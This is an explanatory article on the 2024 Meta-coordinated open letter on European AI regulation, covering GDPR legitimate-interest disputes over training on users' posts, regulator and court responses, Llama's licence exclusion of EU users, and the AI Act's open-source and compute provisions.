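# The 2024 Meta-led open letter on AI regulation in Europe, and the replies to it

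## What the op-ed and the letter said

*Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* is an open letter that 49 executives, researchers and heads of institutes addressed to European policymakers and regulators on 19 September 2024. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, coordinated it. The signatories argued that inconsistent decisions by privacy regulators were keeping companies from training AI on European data, and that Europeans would go without the newest models as a result. Four weeks earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and Daniel Ek, then chief executive of the Swedish music service Spotify, had made a similar case in an op-ed in The Economist. Both texts came out of a dispute that had started in the spring, when Meta told its European regulator how it wanted to use its users' posts.

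### The GDPR and its regulators

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is the EU's law on personal data. A company needs one of the legal grounds the law lists to use such data. The best known is consent. Another, "legitimate interest", lets a company use the data without consent unless people's rights outweigh its need for the data.

National regulators, the data protection authorities, enforce the law. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with its lead authority, the one in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Google and Apple also have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the DPC handles much of the enforcement against large technology companies. It can suspend or prohibit a company's use of data throughout the EU, but it works with its counterparts in other countries.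 The national authorities agree common positions in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), and any authority can ask the EDPB for a formal opinion.

### From the training plan to the letter

In March 2024, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta told the commission that it planned to train its large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, on posts that adults had made public on Facebook and Instagram. From 22 May Meta sent people in Europe more than two billion notifications and emails about the plan, each with a link to an objection form.

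Stefano Fratta, who worked on privacy policy at Meta, explained the plan publicly on 10 June in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024). Meta would train its models on public posts, comments and photos with their captions, but not on private messages between friends and family or anything from the accounts of under-18s. It relied on legitimate interest rather than consent, so people who didn't want their data used had to object. Fratta argued that a model trained without this material would misunderstand regional languages, cultures and the topics people were discussing online, and added that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

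Meta planned to start training AI on Instagram and Facebook users' personal data on 26 June. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, one of Germany's regional regulators, advised users to object before then because personal data can't simply be removed from a trained model. Its press release, *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), noted that European authorities were still working out whether legitimate interest was enough or Meta needed consent, and called a uniform Europe-wide assessment "urgently required". A regulator was therefore asking in June for part of what the letter's signatories would ask for in September.

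Meta met the Data Protection Commission (DPC) on 13 June and announced the next day that it would pause its planned AI training. In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the DPC welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause". In an update to its post of 10 June, Meta wrote that it was disappointed by a request from the DPC, made on behalf of the European authorities, and called the delay "a step backwards for European innovation". Some press reports described an order or a ban, but neither Meta nor the DPC did. The DPC later said that it had raised concerns and that Meta had then told it of the pause. Whether the training would have been lawful remained unresolved. Meta also held back Meta AI, its chatbot assistant, saying that without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience".

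A month later the dispute spread from training data to the release of models. On 17 July the news site Axios reported that Meta would withhold its next multimodal model, and later ones, from customers in the EU. Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text, and Meta wanted them for products such as its Ray-Ban smart glasses. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". European companies could not use the models even though Meta was releasing them under an open licence, and firms outside Europe might be unable to sell products in Europe that used them. Meta would still release a larger text-only version of Llama 3, its language model, in the EU.

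Meta told Axios that it planned to launch the new model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical data law. A representative complained that EU regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because Meta had written in June that the pause would also give it time to deal with requests from the British regulator.

The op-ed followed on 21 August, and Meta and Spotify reposted it on their own sites two days later. In September, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI training, with the stated aim of Europe-wide harmonisation. That month it also resolved a High Court dispute with the social network X over personal data and AI training, and opened an inquiry into one of Google's models, according to RTÉ's *Tech companies warn over EU AI regulation*.

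### The Draghi report

On 9 September, ten days before the letter, the European Commission released a long report on the EU's economy by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had asked him to write it. Critics of EU regulation could now cite a much more authoritative text than an op-ed by two chief executives.

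In *The future of European competitiveness*, Draghi (2024) counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He wrote that limits on storing and processing data raise compliance costs and make it harder to build large data sets for training AI. He also criticised the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, for placing extra requirements on general-purpose models above a computing-power threshold that some leading models had already passed. According to a summary by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), he was also concerned about unclear overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) judged that Draghi criticised those two laws most sharply.

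Regulation is only one part of Draghi's diagnosis, though. He said the root cause of Europe's weakness in digital technology was a static industrial structure, in which low investment and low innovation feed each other. He also listed further causes, including poor commercialisation of university research and a shortage of computing power. Meta is not an obvious victim of regulation on this account. Draghi argued that the burden favours larger companies, often from outside the EU, because only they can afford to comply.

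The letter does not mention Draghi. But Protothema's *AI* (2024), a Greek news report from the day the letter was published, reports that the letter's authors said they were echoing Draghi's report. The timing made the connection easy to draw.

### The argument of the letter

The signatories' case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. "Open" models, which anyone can use, modify and build on without charge, and multimodal models bring large gains. They speed up medical research, give small firms tools that they could never build themselves, and could add hundreds of billions of euros to the European economy.
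2. Building such models for Europeans requires European data. Companies will invest the necessary tens of billions only under clear and consistently applied rules that let them use it, and models trained without it will not reflect European knowledge, culture or languages.
3. Regulators' decisions about that data have become "fragmented and unpredictable", and the data protection authorities have created "huge uncertainty" about what companies may use.
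4. Europe will therefore miss out on these models, unless regulators adopt a "modern interpretation" of the GDPR and take quick, uniform decisions that allow training on European data.

The gains in the first premise are the least documented part of the argument. The signatories gave no source for the hundreds of billions. Ericsson's *Open letter* (2024), the copy on a signatory's website, adds that research suggests generative AI could raise global GDP by 10 percent over a decade. The Irish Examiner's *Europe to miss out on AI advances due to 'inconsistent' regulations* traces that figure to the bank JP Morgan. The estimate covers all generative AI worldwide, so it doesn't show how much Europe would lose by having closed models instead of open ones, or models not trained on Europeans' Facebook posts. The signatories' more specific point about openness is about control, because an organisation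 that can download a model can adapt it on its own machines without having to send its data to anyone else.

The signatories also did not explain why limits on training with European data would prevent Europeans from having the models. A company that cannot train on European posts may produce models with less knowledge of Europe, but it can still release them there. Meta itself planned to release the text-only Llama in the EU while its European training was on hold. Europeans would lose access altogether only if a company decided to withhold the product.

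The closing demand goes beyond the "regulatory certainty" of the title. The signatories wanted decisions that were consistent and that also "enable European data to be used in AI training". Consistency alone would not have let Meta go ahead. A prompt ruling that companies in all member states must get consent before training on anyone's posts would have provided certainty, but it would not have satisfied the signatories.

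The letter circulated in more than one wording, and they asked for it more openly in some copies than in others. *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes a version in which Europe can "reassert the principle of harmonisation" and the words about a modern interpretation are missing. In that version the alternative is to "betray" the ambitions of the single market, where the other copies have "contradict". *Open letter*, from the German technology site heise online, quotes a sentence promoting Meta's AI assistant as on track to become the most used in the world by the end of the year. That sentence is in neither Ericsson's copy nor the one with the full list of signatories. It is unclear which wording came first.

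### How the op-ed differed

The two texts overlap considerably and include a nearly identical sentence about public institutions using open models to speed up medical research and preserve languages. But the op-ed identifies the problem more explicitly as Meta's. In *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI*, Zuckerberg and Ek (2024) wrote that regulators had told Meta to delay training on public posts. They said that Meta had broken no law and that the delay was due to regulators who "haven't agreed on how to proceed". They named "Llama multimodal" as the product Europeans would not get. The letter makes the same complaint without tying it to Meta, saying that unnamed authorities have intervened and that unnamed models will fail to understand Europe. Apart from the line that heise online quoted, Meta appears only among the signatures.

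Zuckerberg and Ek also made a wider criticism in the op-ed, accepting regulation of known harms but objecting to "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms" from new technologies such as open-source AI. They named no law there, but the description fits the AI Act better than the GDPR, their next example. They called the GDPR a "directive", which is the kind of EU law that each country writes into its own statutes. It is a regulation and applies directly, so differences between countries come mostly from how authorities read and enforce the same text. Zuckerberg and Ek also complained that Europe has too few large technology companies and start-ups, and that talent leaves. Ek gave the example of Spotify, which credits its success to early investment in AI and hopes that open models will help listeners discover more artists.

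The letter leaves out the op-ed's attack on regulating theoretical harms, and the only law it names is the GDPR. Much of the press still took it as a protest against the AI Act, because the Act had come into force at the beginning of August. The trade publication Capacity Media ran the headline *Meta, Ericsson, SAP warn EU AI Act may hinder innovation and competitiveness*. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, pointed out that the letter "is not meant to challenge" the AI Act, and heise online made the same correction. The AFP news agency's report, which Fortune ran as *Spotify, Meta and others blast EU's decision-making on AI and data privacy* (2024), described the letter correctly on the first morning. Axios had already drawn the distinction in July, when it reported that Meta's concern was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR.

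Tremolada, in *'EU changes course on Ai and data'* in the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, noted that the letter never mentions the AI Act but took its real target to be all the digital law from von der Leyen's first term, including the acts on digital services, markets and data. Zuckerberg and Ek's complaint about "overlapping regulations" gives this broader reading some support, but the letter itself gives it very little.

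### Who signed, and where it appeared

Thirty-five of the 49 signatories came from companies. Some ran or chaired large ones: SAP, Ericsson, Spotify, thyssenkrupp, Pirelli, EssilorLuxottica and the holding company Exor. Patrick Collison of the payments firm Stripe signed without giving an affiliation. Many of the rest led start-ups and smaller technology firms, including Nabla, Photoroom, Flower Labs and Adaptive ML. Zuckerberg and chief AI scientist Yann LeCun signed for Meta. LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that the EU should harmonise its rules to avoid becoming "a technological backwater".

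Six were researchers, including Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi of the University of Milan and Josef Sivic of the Czech Technical University. The other eight represented think tanks, trade associations and campaign groups, such as the Tony Blair Institute, the Brussels think tank ECIPE, the Digital Poland Association and the Consumer Choice Center Europe. Nobody signed for Mistral of France or Aleph Alpha of Germany, the two companies that ANSA had described a week earlier as Europe's few champions in generative AI.

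Press counts of the signatories vary. Pinsent Masons gave 49, which matches the published list. ANSA's *Businesses, researchers urge EU to change AI strategy* (2024) rounded this to fifty researchers and companies, while Protothema counted thirty companies and gave no number for the researchers and associations. MediaPost's *Criteo, Ericsson, Meta, Others Sign Open Letter To EU On AI Regulation* named four firms and "55 other companies". That figure is too high even as a count of people, and the list has only about 33 companies.

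The letter appeared on a dedicated website, euneedsai.com, and in newspapers, including the Irish Examiner and, as an advertisement, the Financial Times. Tremolada reported that Zuckerberg had financed its publication. Ericsson posted the text on its own site the same day, describing the letter as "coordinated by Meta".

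## Were the EU's data rules fragmented?

The signatories combined three complaints when they called regulators' decisions "fragmented and unpredictable": the law differs between EU countries, regulators interpret the same law differently, and they take too long to decide. The evidence is stronger for some of these complaints than for others.

The law itself hardly differs between member states, since the GDPR applies directly in all of them, but national rules matter in some cases. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the regulators' joint guidance on AI training, mentions in a footnote an Italian provision that bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection law. A company that had trained a model unlawfully might therefore have more trouble in Italy than elsewhere. But the signatories didn't point to any such national rule.

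Regulators have much more room to disagree about whether legitimate interest covers a given case.

### The legitimate-interest test

A company has to pass all three steps of the test. Suppose a woman publicly posts a photo on Instagram of a friend in a hospital bed, with a caption that names him and says he has cancer. Meta wants to train a chatbot on the post.

Meta must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly described and not speculative. The EDPB says that developing a chatbot to assist users may qualify, so Meta would probably meet this requirement.

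The next requirement is that Meta needs the data. Regulators ask whether using the post would serve the purpose and whether something less intrusive would serve it as well. A model can learn how people write about illness without learning this man's name, and the EDPB suggests replacing real names with invented ones, a safeguard that may suit language models. Removing him from the photo is harder. Meta could answer that training requires a huge number of posts and that nobody can reliably anonymise them all.

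Meta's interest must then outweigh the rights of the people concerned. Much depends on whether they could reasonably expect this use of their data. The woman chose to make the post public, has a Meta account and received a notice telling her how to object. Her friend did not post the photo and may not know it is online, a factor the EDPB tells regulators to consider. Meta accepts objections from people without accounts, but he would have to know there was something to object to. Meta could improve its position with safeguards beyond its legal duties, such as an unconditional opt-out before training starts or filters that stop the chatbot from repeating personal details. Two careful regulators could still reach different conclusions about him.

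Passing the legitimate interest test would not by itself make the training lawful, because the GDPR separately prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one. One exception covers information that a person has clearly chosen to make public, but the friend made no such choice. The EU's Court of Justice broadened the problem in a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. It held that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate out the sensitive items, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. On a literal reading, a single hospital photo could block the use of millions of other posts. The EDPB quoted this ruling but expressly left sensitive data out of its analysis.

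### noyb's complaints

The campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints against Meta in 11 European countries on 6 June 2024, more than three months before the letter (noyb, 2024). It asked the authorities to use an urgency procedure to stop the training before it began.

In the version of its *Complaint* (2024) sent to the DPC, noyb argued that Meta had no valid legal ground. The Court of Justice had already rejected legitimate interest as a basis for Meta's targeted advertising, and noyb considered AI training an even broader use of the same data. The precedent helps noyb but does not decide the matter. In the same case, as the EDPB notes, the court thought it "doubtful" that improving a product could justify processing on that scale, but did not rule it out in principle.

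The GDPR requires a company to specify why it is collecting data and limits later use for other purposes. Meta's privacy policy referred to "artificial intelligence technology", which noyb said describes a technique rather than a purpose and could cover anything from a chatbot to credit scoring. The group also argued that people who had joined Facebook or Instagram years earlier had not signed up for AI training.

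Finally, noyb objected to the opt-out, saying that Meta should have asked for consent instead of leaving some 400 million people to find a form that required personal reasons for objecting. According to the complaint, Meta had also admitted that it could not reliably separate sensitive data from other data or remove anyone's data from a trained model.

Some of these objections concerned the wording of the privacy policy, which was much broader than what Meta planned to do. noyb warned about private images and dormant accounts, and four days later Meta said publicly that it would use only public content from adults. The objections about legal basis, old posts and consent also applied to this narrower plan.

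Zuckerberg and Ek's statement in August that Meta had broken no law was premature. The complaints had disputed whether the planned training would be lawful. No regulator or court had found a violation, but none had ruled on the training either, because Meta had paused before the planned start.

Meta's defenders thought noyb was demanding the impossible. In the June 2024 commentary *Irish DPA's Request to Meta Is a Misguided Move*, Lisinska argued that people who post publicly accept that others will reuse what they write, and that collecting consent from billions of users is not feasible. In May 2025, the legal scholar Barczentewicz argued in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* that developers who scrape the web cannot ask everyone for consent, and that noyb's side appeared to accept legitimate interest as their legal basis. He thought it would be odd to apply a stricter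 rule to a company that can notify its users and let them object.

noyb's answer, also from May 2025, was that Meta did not need everybody. If 10 percent of its users agreed, noyb said, it would have enough material to learn European languages, and rivals such as OpenAI and Mistral had built better models without access to social media data. noyb gave no evidence for the 10 percent. Still, the argument goes directly to the second step of the test, since training on volunteers' posts would be less intrusive if it worked as well. It would not help the friend in the hospital bed, who cannot consent through someone else's account.

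### What the regulators and the Commission replied

The regulators did disagree, and some of the evidence predates the letter. On 4 June 2024 Norway's authority called it "doubtful" that Meta's approach was legal. *AI hot mess* (Pesch 2025), a German legal scholar's account of the litigation, lists a July 2024 discussion paper in which the Hamburg authority argued that large language models are not personal data. If so, people could not use the GDPR to have themselves removed from a finished model. When the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on 4 September, fifteen days before the letter, it stated that the national authorities had no harmonised position.

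These differences had not yet led to contradictory orders. The Italian authority passed noyb's complaint on to the DPC on 31 July, according to noyb. Austria's authority rejected the request for an urgency procedure on 9 August and sent the complaint it had received to the DPC three weeks later, according to noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. In practice, Meta was dealing with one lead regulator and a request to pause.

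On the day of the letter, Schrems conceded part of its argument. Meyer (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation*, quotes him saying, "They are absolutely right that there are conflicting views from the DPAs" (data protection authorities). He added that some of their guidelines showed a poor understanding of how language models work. Schrems's complaints had led to the pause, so his concession is strong evidence that the authorities did disagree. It does not support the letter's remedy, because Schrems wanted regulators to agree on consent.

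The European Commission also replied that month, in a statement to The Wall Street Journal. According to OODA Loop's *Meta to European Union*, a summary of the newspaper's report, the Commission said it was stepping up support for AI innovation and that the next justice commissioner would be expected to make data protection law respond to both commercial and law enforcement needs. The summary includes no defence of the regulators by the Commission.

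Des Hogan, the DPC's chair, and his fellow commissioner Dale Sunderland responded in November 2024 in a Euronews interview with Kroet, *Irish privacy watchdog awaiting clarity from EU on AI regulation*. Hogan said that the DPC's request to the EDPB was its first of this kind and was meant to ensure harmonisation. Unlike the signatories, he described the inconsistency as one between companies, saying that "a lot of companies were doing things differently." Asked about the signatories' complaints, he said that the companies knew the Irish position "very well" from bilateral meetings, and that some were unhappy with it.

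### The delay and the EDPB's opinion

Meta began training on 27 May 2025, eleven months later than it had first planned. Britain's experience suggests that the process could have been faster. Britain has almost the same law but a single regulator. Meta promised an easier opt-out there and resumed its plans in September 2024, three months after pausing them. However, the British regulator had not formally approved the training and was still monitoring it.

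The DPC requested an opinion from the EDPB nearly twelve weeks after Meta announced the pause. The EDPB then had eight weeks from 13 September, when the file was complete, plus a six-week extension for complex matters. It adopted the opinion on 17 December, three days before the deadline. The procedure for producing a common European position was already under way when the signatories called for one.

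In the opinion the EDPB settled several general points:

- Companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and deploy AI models if they pass the three steps. The GDPR does not rank consent above it.
- A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must carry only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training subjects' data or obtain it through queries. This went against the broad view that Hamburg had taken in July.
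- If a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can impose fines or order it to delete data or even the model itself, as long as the measure is proportionate.

The EDPB did not say whether Meta's plan was lawful. It left national authorities to apply each step case by case. It did not address sensitive data or analyse whether AI training is compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, which left two of noyb's main objections unanswered.

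National authorities must take "utmost account" of such an opinion, and the EDPB (2025) noted in a webinar that a later dispute over a specific case could lead to a binding decision. Hogan said in a Data Protection Commission (2024) statement that the opinion brought "much needed clarity". The privacy professionals' association IAPP was more cautious, warning in an analysis that authorities might still diverge over when a model is anonymous. The opinion gave regulators a common method, but not the uniform decision the signatories had asked for.

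### The start of training and the Cologne ruling

After the opinion, Meta revised its plan and submitted new documents to the Data Protection Commission (DPC), which collected comments from the other authorities. The DPC listed Meta's changes in a statement on 21 May 2025. Meta gave users longer notice and an objection form that was easier to use and worked inside the apps and in every European country. It also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering training data and the model's output, and revised its written assessments of legitimate interest and of compatibility with the original purpose. The DPC required a report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

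The DPC did not declare the training lawful in that statement. Barczentewicz took it to imply that the regulator had no objection, while Pesch read it as permission subject to conditions. A week earlier, noyb had insisted that Meta had no "green light" from the authorities. According to Barczentewicz, the Dutch, French and Italian authorities said in April that they were still assessing the plan's legality, the effectiveness of the opt-out and the use of old posts.

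noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May. It threatened an EU-wide injunction and a class action, and calculated that damages of €500 for each of 400 million users would come to €200 billion. The sum illustrates the possible exposure and does not come from any award. Meta replied that it was "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", as Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025) reported.

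A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had already gone to court, asking the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May for an injunction. According to the judgment, which the organisation has posted online, Meta by then intended to train on adults' interactions with its AI as well as on public posts.

For a few days, it looked as if Germany might diverge from the rest of the EU. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, cited press reports that the Hamburg authority had opened urgent proceedings to keep Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three months. Its commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, appeared at the court hearing on 22 May. Two people who were there told Pesch that Fuchs abandoned his earlier view of language models at the hearing and expressed serious concerns about Meta's plan. He seems to have objected mainly to the use of old posts, since heise's *Urgent decision*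 reported that he considered it legally possible to use data published after mid-2024.

The court rejected the application the next day. In its view, Meta had a legitimate purpose and no less intrusive way to achieve it as effectively, because training requires large amounts of data that nobody can fully and reliably anonymise. The court also found that Meta's interest outweighed that of users, who had known of the plan since 2024 and could object. On 27 May Fuchs dropped his proceedings, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European stance, and Meta started training the same day.

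Pesch is highly critical of the ruling. The judges relied on informal statements from a Meta manager, although German procedure calls for formal declarations with criminal penalties for falsehood. In her view, they also gave too much weight to a short statement, without legal reasoning, that the DPC issued the night before the hearing. Her account of the hearing comes partly from someone on the losing side, but an independent observer confirmed it. The judgment followed a quick review in urgent proceedings. It is final, but the parties can still bring a full case.

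### Rulings and enforcement since

On 12 August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a second challenge in Germany, brought by a Dutch foundation, without ruling on the merits because the matter was not urgent enough. Three months later the Commission proposed writing legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR.

noyb's complaints took far longer than Meta's approval process. The DPC issued a decision on one of them on 16 March 2026, 21 months after noyb had filed it, and noyb lists the case as lost, without giving the grounds. The charge of slowness therefore holds for people who complained about Meta at least as much as for Meta itself.

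*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Data Protection Commission's September review of its supervision of AI since 2021, still devoted a chapter to advocating guidance and a harmonised EU approach. Meta has kept the opt-out. When it introduced new terms on using people's data for AI in October 2026, users in the EU and Britain could object to certain uses, according to Cole's *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (2026).

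The largest penalty in this period concerned different data. Holzhofer (2026) reports in *805 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Meta Platforms Ireland* that the Italian authority, rather than the DPC, fined Meta €805 million in November 2026 for accessing private photos on users' phones without separate, informed consent. The DPC has moved on to newer products. On 4 December, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), it said it had spent recent weeks in talks with several global technology companies about AI agents and the training of the models behind them.

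## Were open models being kept out of Europe?

The letter's signatories warned that the EU would "miss out" on open and multimodal models. That could happen if a law barred their release or if developers withheld them. A ban on training with certain data would not by itself keep a model out of the EU.

In September 2024 no EU law banned open multimodal models, and the regulators' dispute with Meta was about training data. Meta had chosen to withhold its multimodal Llama models from the EU. A European Commission spokesperson quoted by Fortune said that all companies in the EU were expected to abide by data privacy rules.

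### Whom the Llama licences exclude

Meta released Llama 3.2, the first Llama family with multimodal models, on 25 September 2024, six days after the letter. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy and modify the models, provided that users follow a separate *Use Policy*. Under that policy, individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there get no rights to the multimodal models. The restriction doesn't apply to the text-only models or to people who only use a product containing the multimodal ones. Visitors to Hugging Face, where many developers download open models, saw a notice that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU", as Durner reported in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*.

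In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta explains how this works in practice. Suppose that a start-up in Berlin and another in Boston each want to build an app that describes photographs to blind people. The Berlin company cannot use multimodal Llama, but the Boston company can. It may have developers in a Berlin office build the app, and it may then sell the app in Germany. Those developers may not use the model for their own projects if they are domiciled in the EU. An American subsidiary of the Berlin company could also build the app, provided that the parent took no part.

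These terms were milder than Axios had suggested in July, when it seemed that firms outside Europe might be unable to sell such products there. They are also odd as a privacy precaution, because they don't match the reach of the GDPR. That law applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are in the European Economic Area (EEA) but not in the EU, and to American companies that offer apps to people in Germany. Yet a Norwegian company may use the models, although Norway's regulator had been quick to question Meta's training plan. Meta's lawyers were aware of the distinction between the EU and the EEA, because the licence refers to the EEA when it sets out which Meta company is the contracting party. The terms mainly hurt European developers, whose American competitors could use the models to sell to the same customers.

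Meta repeated the exclusion almost word for word in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). The technology site The Decoder described it as a new limitation, but only its reach was new. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released that April were multimodal, so EU developers had no text-only version to use. The EDPB had issued its opinion on AI training before the release, and Meta began training on Europeans' posts less than two months after it, but Meta did not lift the restriction. Its FAQ, on a site that now also offers its 2026 models, still lists the restriction for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4.

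### Meta's reasons

According to Meyer, Meta explained that deploying its AI in Europe was not worthwhile if it couldn't train the models to understand European idioms, knowledge and culture. That is a plausible reason to hold back a chatbot but a poor one to hold back an open model, because developers can download the model and train it further on their own European material. Meta released its text-only Llama models in the EU even though they had the same gap in their knowledge. In March 2025 it launched its chatbot there too, two months before it started training on Europeans' posts.

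Other companies accepted limits on data without withdrawing their products. The social network X used Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The DPC made an urgent application to the Irish High Court, and *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) announced that X had agreed to suspend the practice. X made the commitment permanent on 4 September, according to the Data Protection Commission (2024). X kept Grok available throughout, and said in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that it was pleased that people in the EU "can continue to use Grok".

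LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, said in September 2024 that it was not training generative AI on data from members in the EEA or Switzerland, heise online reported in *Microsoft subsidiary*. It too kept offering AI features in Europe. Six months later, LinkedIn told the DPC that it wanted to start training on EU members' data. The regulator raised concerns and recommended changes, according to its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025).

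One weakness of the comparison is that X and LinkedIn run their AI as a service, so they can add a filter or switch it off if a regulator objects. Meta cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Under the EDPB's opinion, a model may contain personal data, and regulators can order a company to delete a model trained unlawfully. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records that Llama 4's training data included public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta AI. Even if Meta left out every European account, an American's holiday photos could show Europeans. Meta had also just withdrawn its generative AI from Brazil, after the data protection authority there struck down part of its privacy policy.

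So Meta had grounds for caution about releasing weights. But text-only models can also contain personal data, and weights downloaded in Oslo are as hard to recall as weights downloaded in Berlin. Legal risk may explain why Meta hesitated, but it does not explain why Meta restricted some models and places and not others.

### Other open models and the 10 percent estimate

Europeans could get open multimodal models from other developers. Mistral released Pixtral 12B earlier in September 2024 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict where users live. The Chinese company Alibaba had published small models of the same type under that licence a few weeks before. On the day Meta released Llama 3.2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Molmo, whose largest version was close in size to Meta's. Like Meta, though, Tencent excludes Europeans. Its licence for the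 Hunyuan models does not cover the EU, Britain or South Korea.

The loss to European developers was therefore the difference between Llama and the next-best open model. None of the signatories estimated that difference. Some copies of the letter mention a 10 percent rise in global GDP, but that figure covers all generative AI, so it doesn't measure this loss.

J.P. Morgan originally estimated the possible gain at $7 trillion to $10 trillion, with 10 percent as the upper limit. The signatories presented the top of that range as the estimate. The bank's article gives no ten-year horizon for the gain and no method for calculating it. Mark Murphy, who led the bank's research on American enterprise software, called the bank's position an "extreme bullish outlier view". The article's reasoning is that generative AI raises productivity by making text, code, images and video cheaper to produce. That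 would also be true of closed models, which Europeans already had. The article contains no assumption about open models or EU rules.

### Whether Llama is open source

The signatories used "open" and "open source" interchangeably. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters people can download, even if its licence restricts what they may do with them. Open source is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that maintains the usual definition, requires a licence under which anyone may use, study, modify and share the software for any purpose. For AI it also expects the developer to publish the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a comparable system.

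On 10 April 2025, days after the release of Llama 4, 31 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, about companies that called restricted models open source. Meta was their example. Eighteen signatories were Social Democrats, including Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. The rest included Greens, liberals and two members of the centre-right. In the letter, available as the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), they said that Parliament had intended the Act's open-source exemption for systems without restrictions "on user or use case". They asked the Commission to make clear that models such as Llama did not qualify. They also objected that developers were withholding code and information about training data, which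 small firms need to judge the legal risks of building on a model.

They were right that Llama is not open source, but they misdescribed its licence. They wrote that Meta prohibits using Llama to train other AI systems. Meta had allowed this since Llama 3.1, as long as the new model's name began with "Llama". They also wrote that anyone who builds a highly successful system on Llama has to negotiate a special licence. That clause in the Llama 3.2 licence covers only the few companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model, so a start-up that reached that size later could keep using that version.

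Better evidence was available in the policy, which bars anyone from using Llama for military purposes or to operate critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. It also excludes developers because they live in the EU. The members of Parliament did not mention this exclusion, but a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum discussion *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* did, writing, "Llama 4 is still not Open Source and Europeans are excluded."

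Meta's FAQ carefully describes Llama's terms as "a bespoke commercial license", which it says balances open access with protections against misuse. There is a reasonable case for that description. Most businesses outside the EU can use and adapt Llama and sell products built on it without paying, and few are affected by restrictions on uses such as running power grids. Meta also says it cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or what comes out, which supports the signatories' point about control over data. But Meta keeps some control over the model, because it can terminate the licence of anyone who breaches it, and that user must then delete the model.

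Critics accused Meta of "open source washing", City AM reported in *Meta*, its article on the company's clash with EU regulation. Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, discussed a theory that Meta may have used the label to benefit from the AI Act's special rules for open-source models, which do not require models to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, however, the Commission treated licences that restrict use above a certain number of users as falling outside the Act's open-source exemption.

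### The AI Act and "theoretical harms"

The open-source exemption is narrower than the argument over it might suggest. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers are exempt from only the first two duties. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that even this exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Developers of those models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

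The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Two of the six are for computing the model's prediction and four for working out how to correct it. Meta's paper on Llama 3 gives 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest text-only model:

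6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

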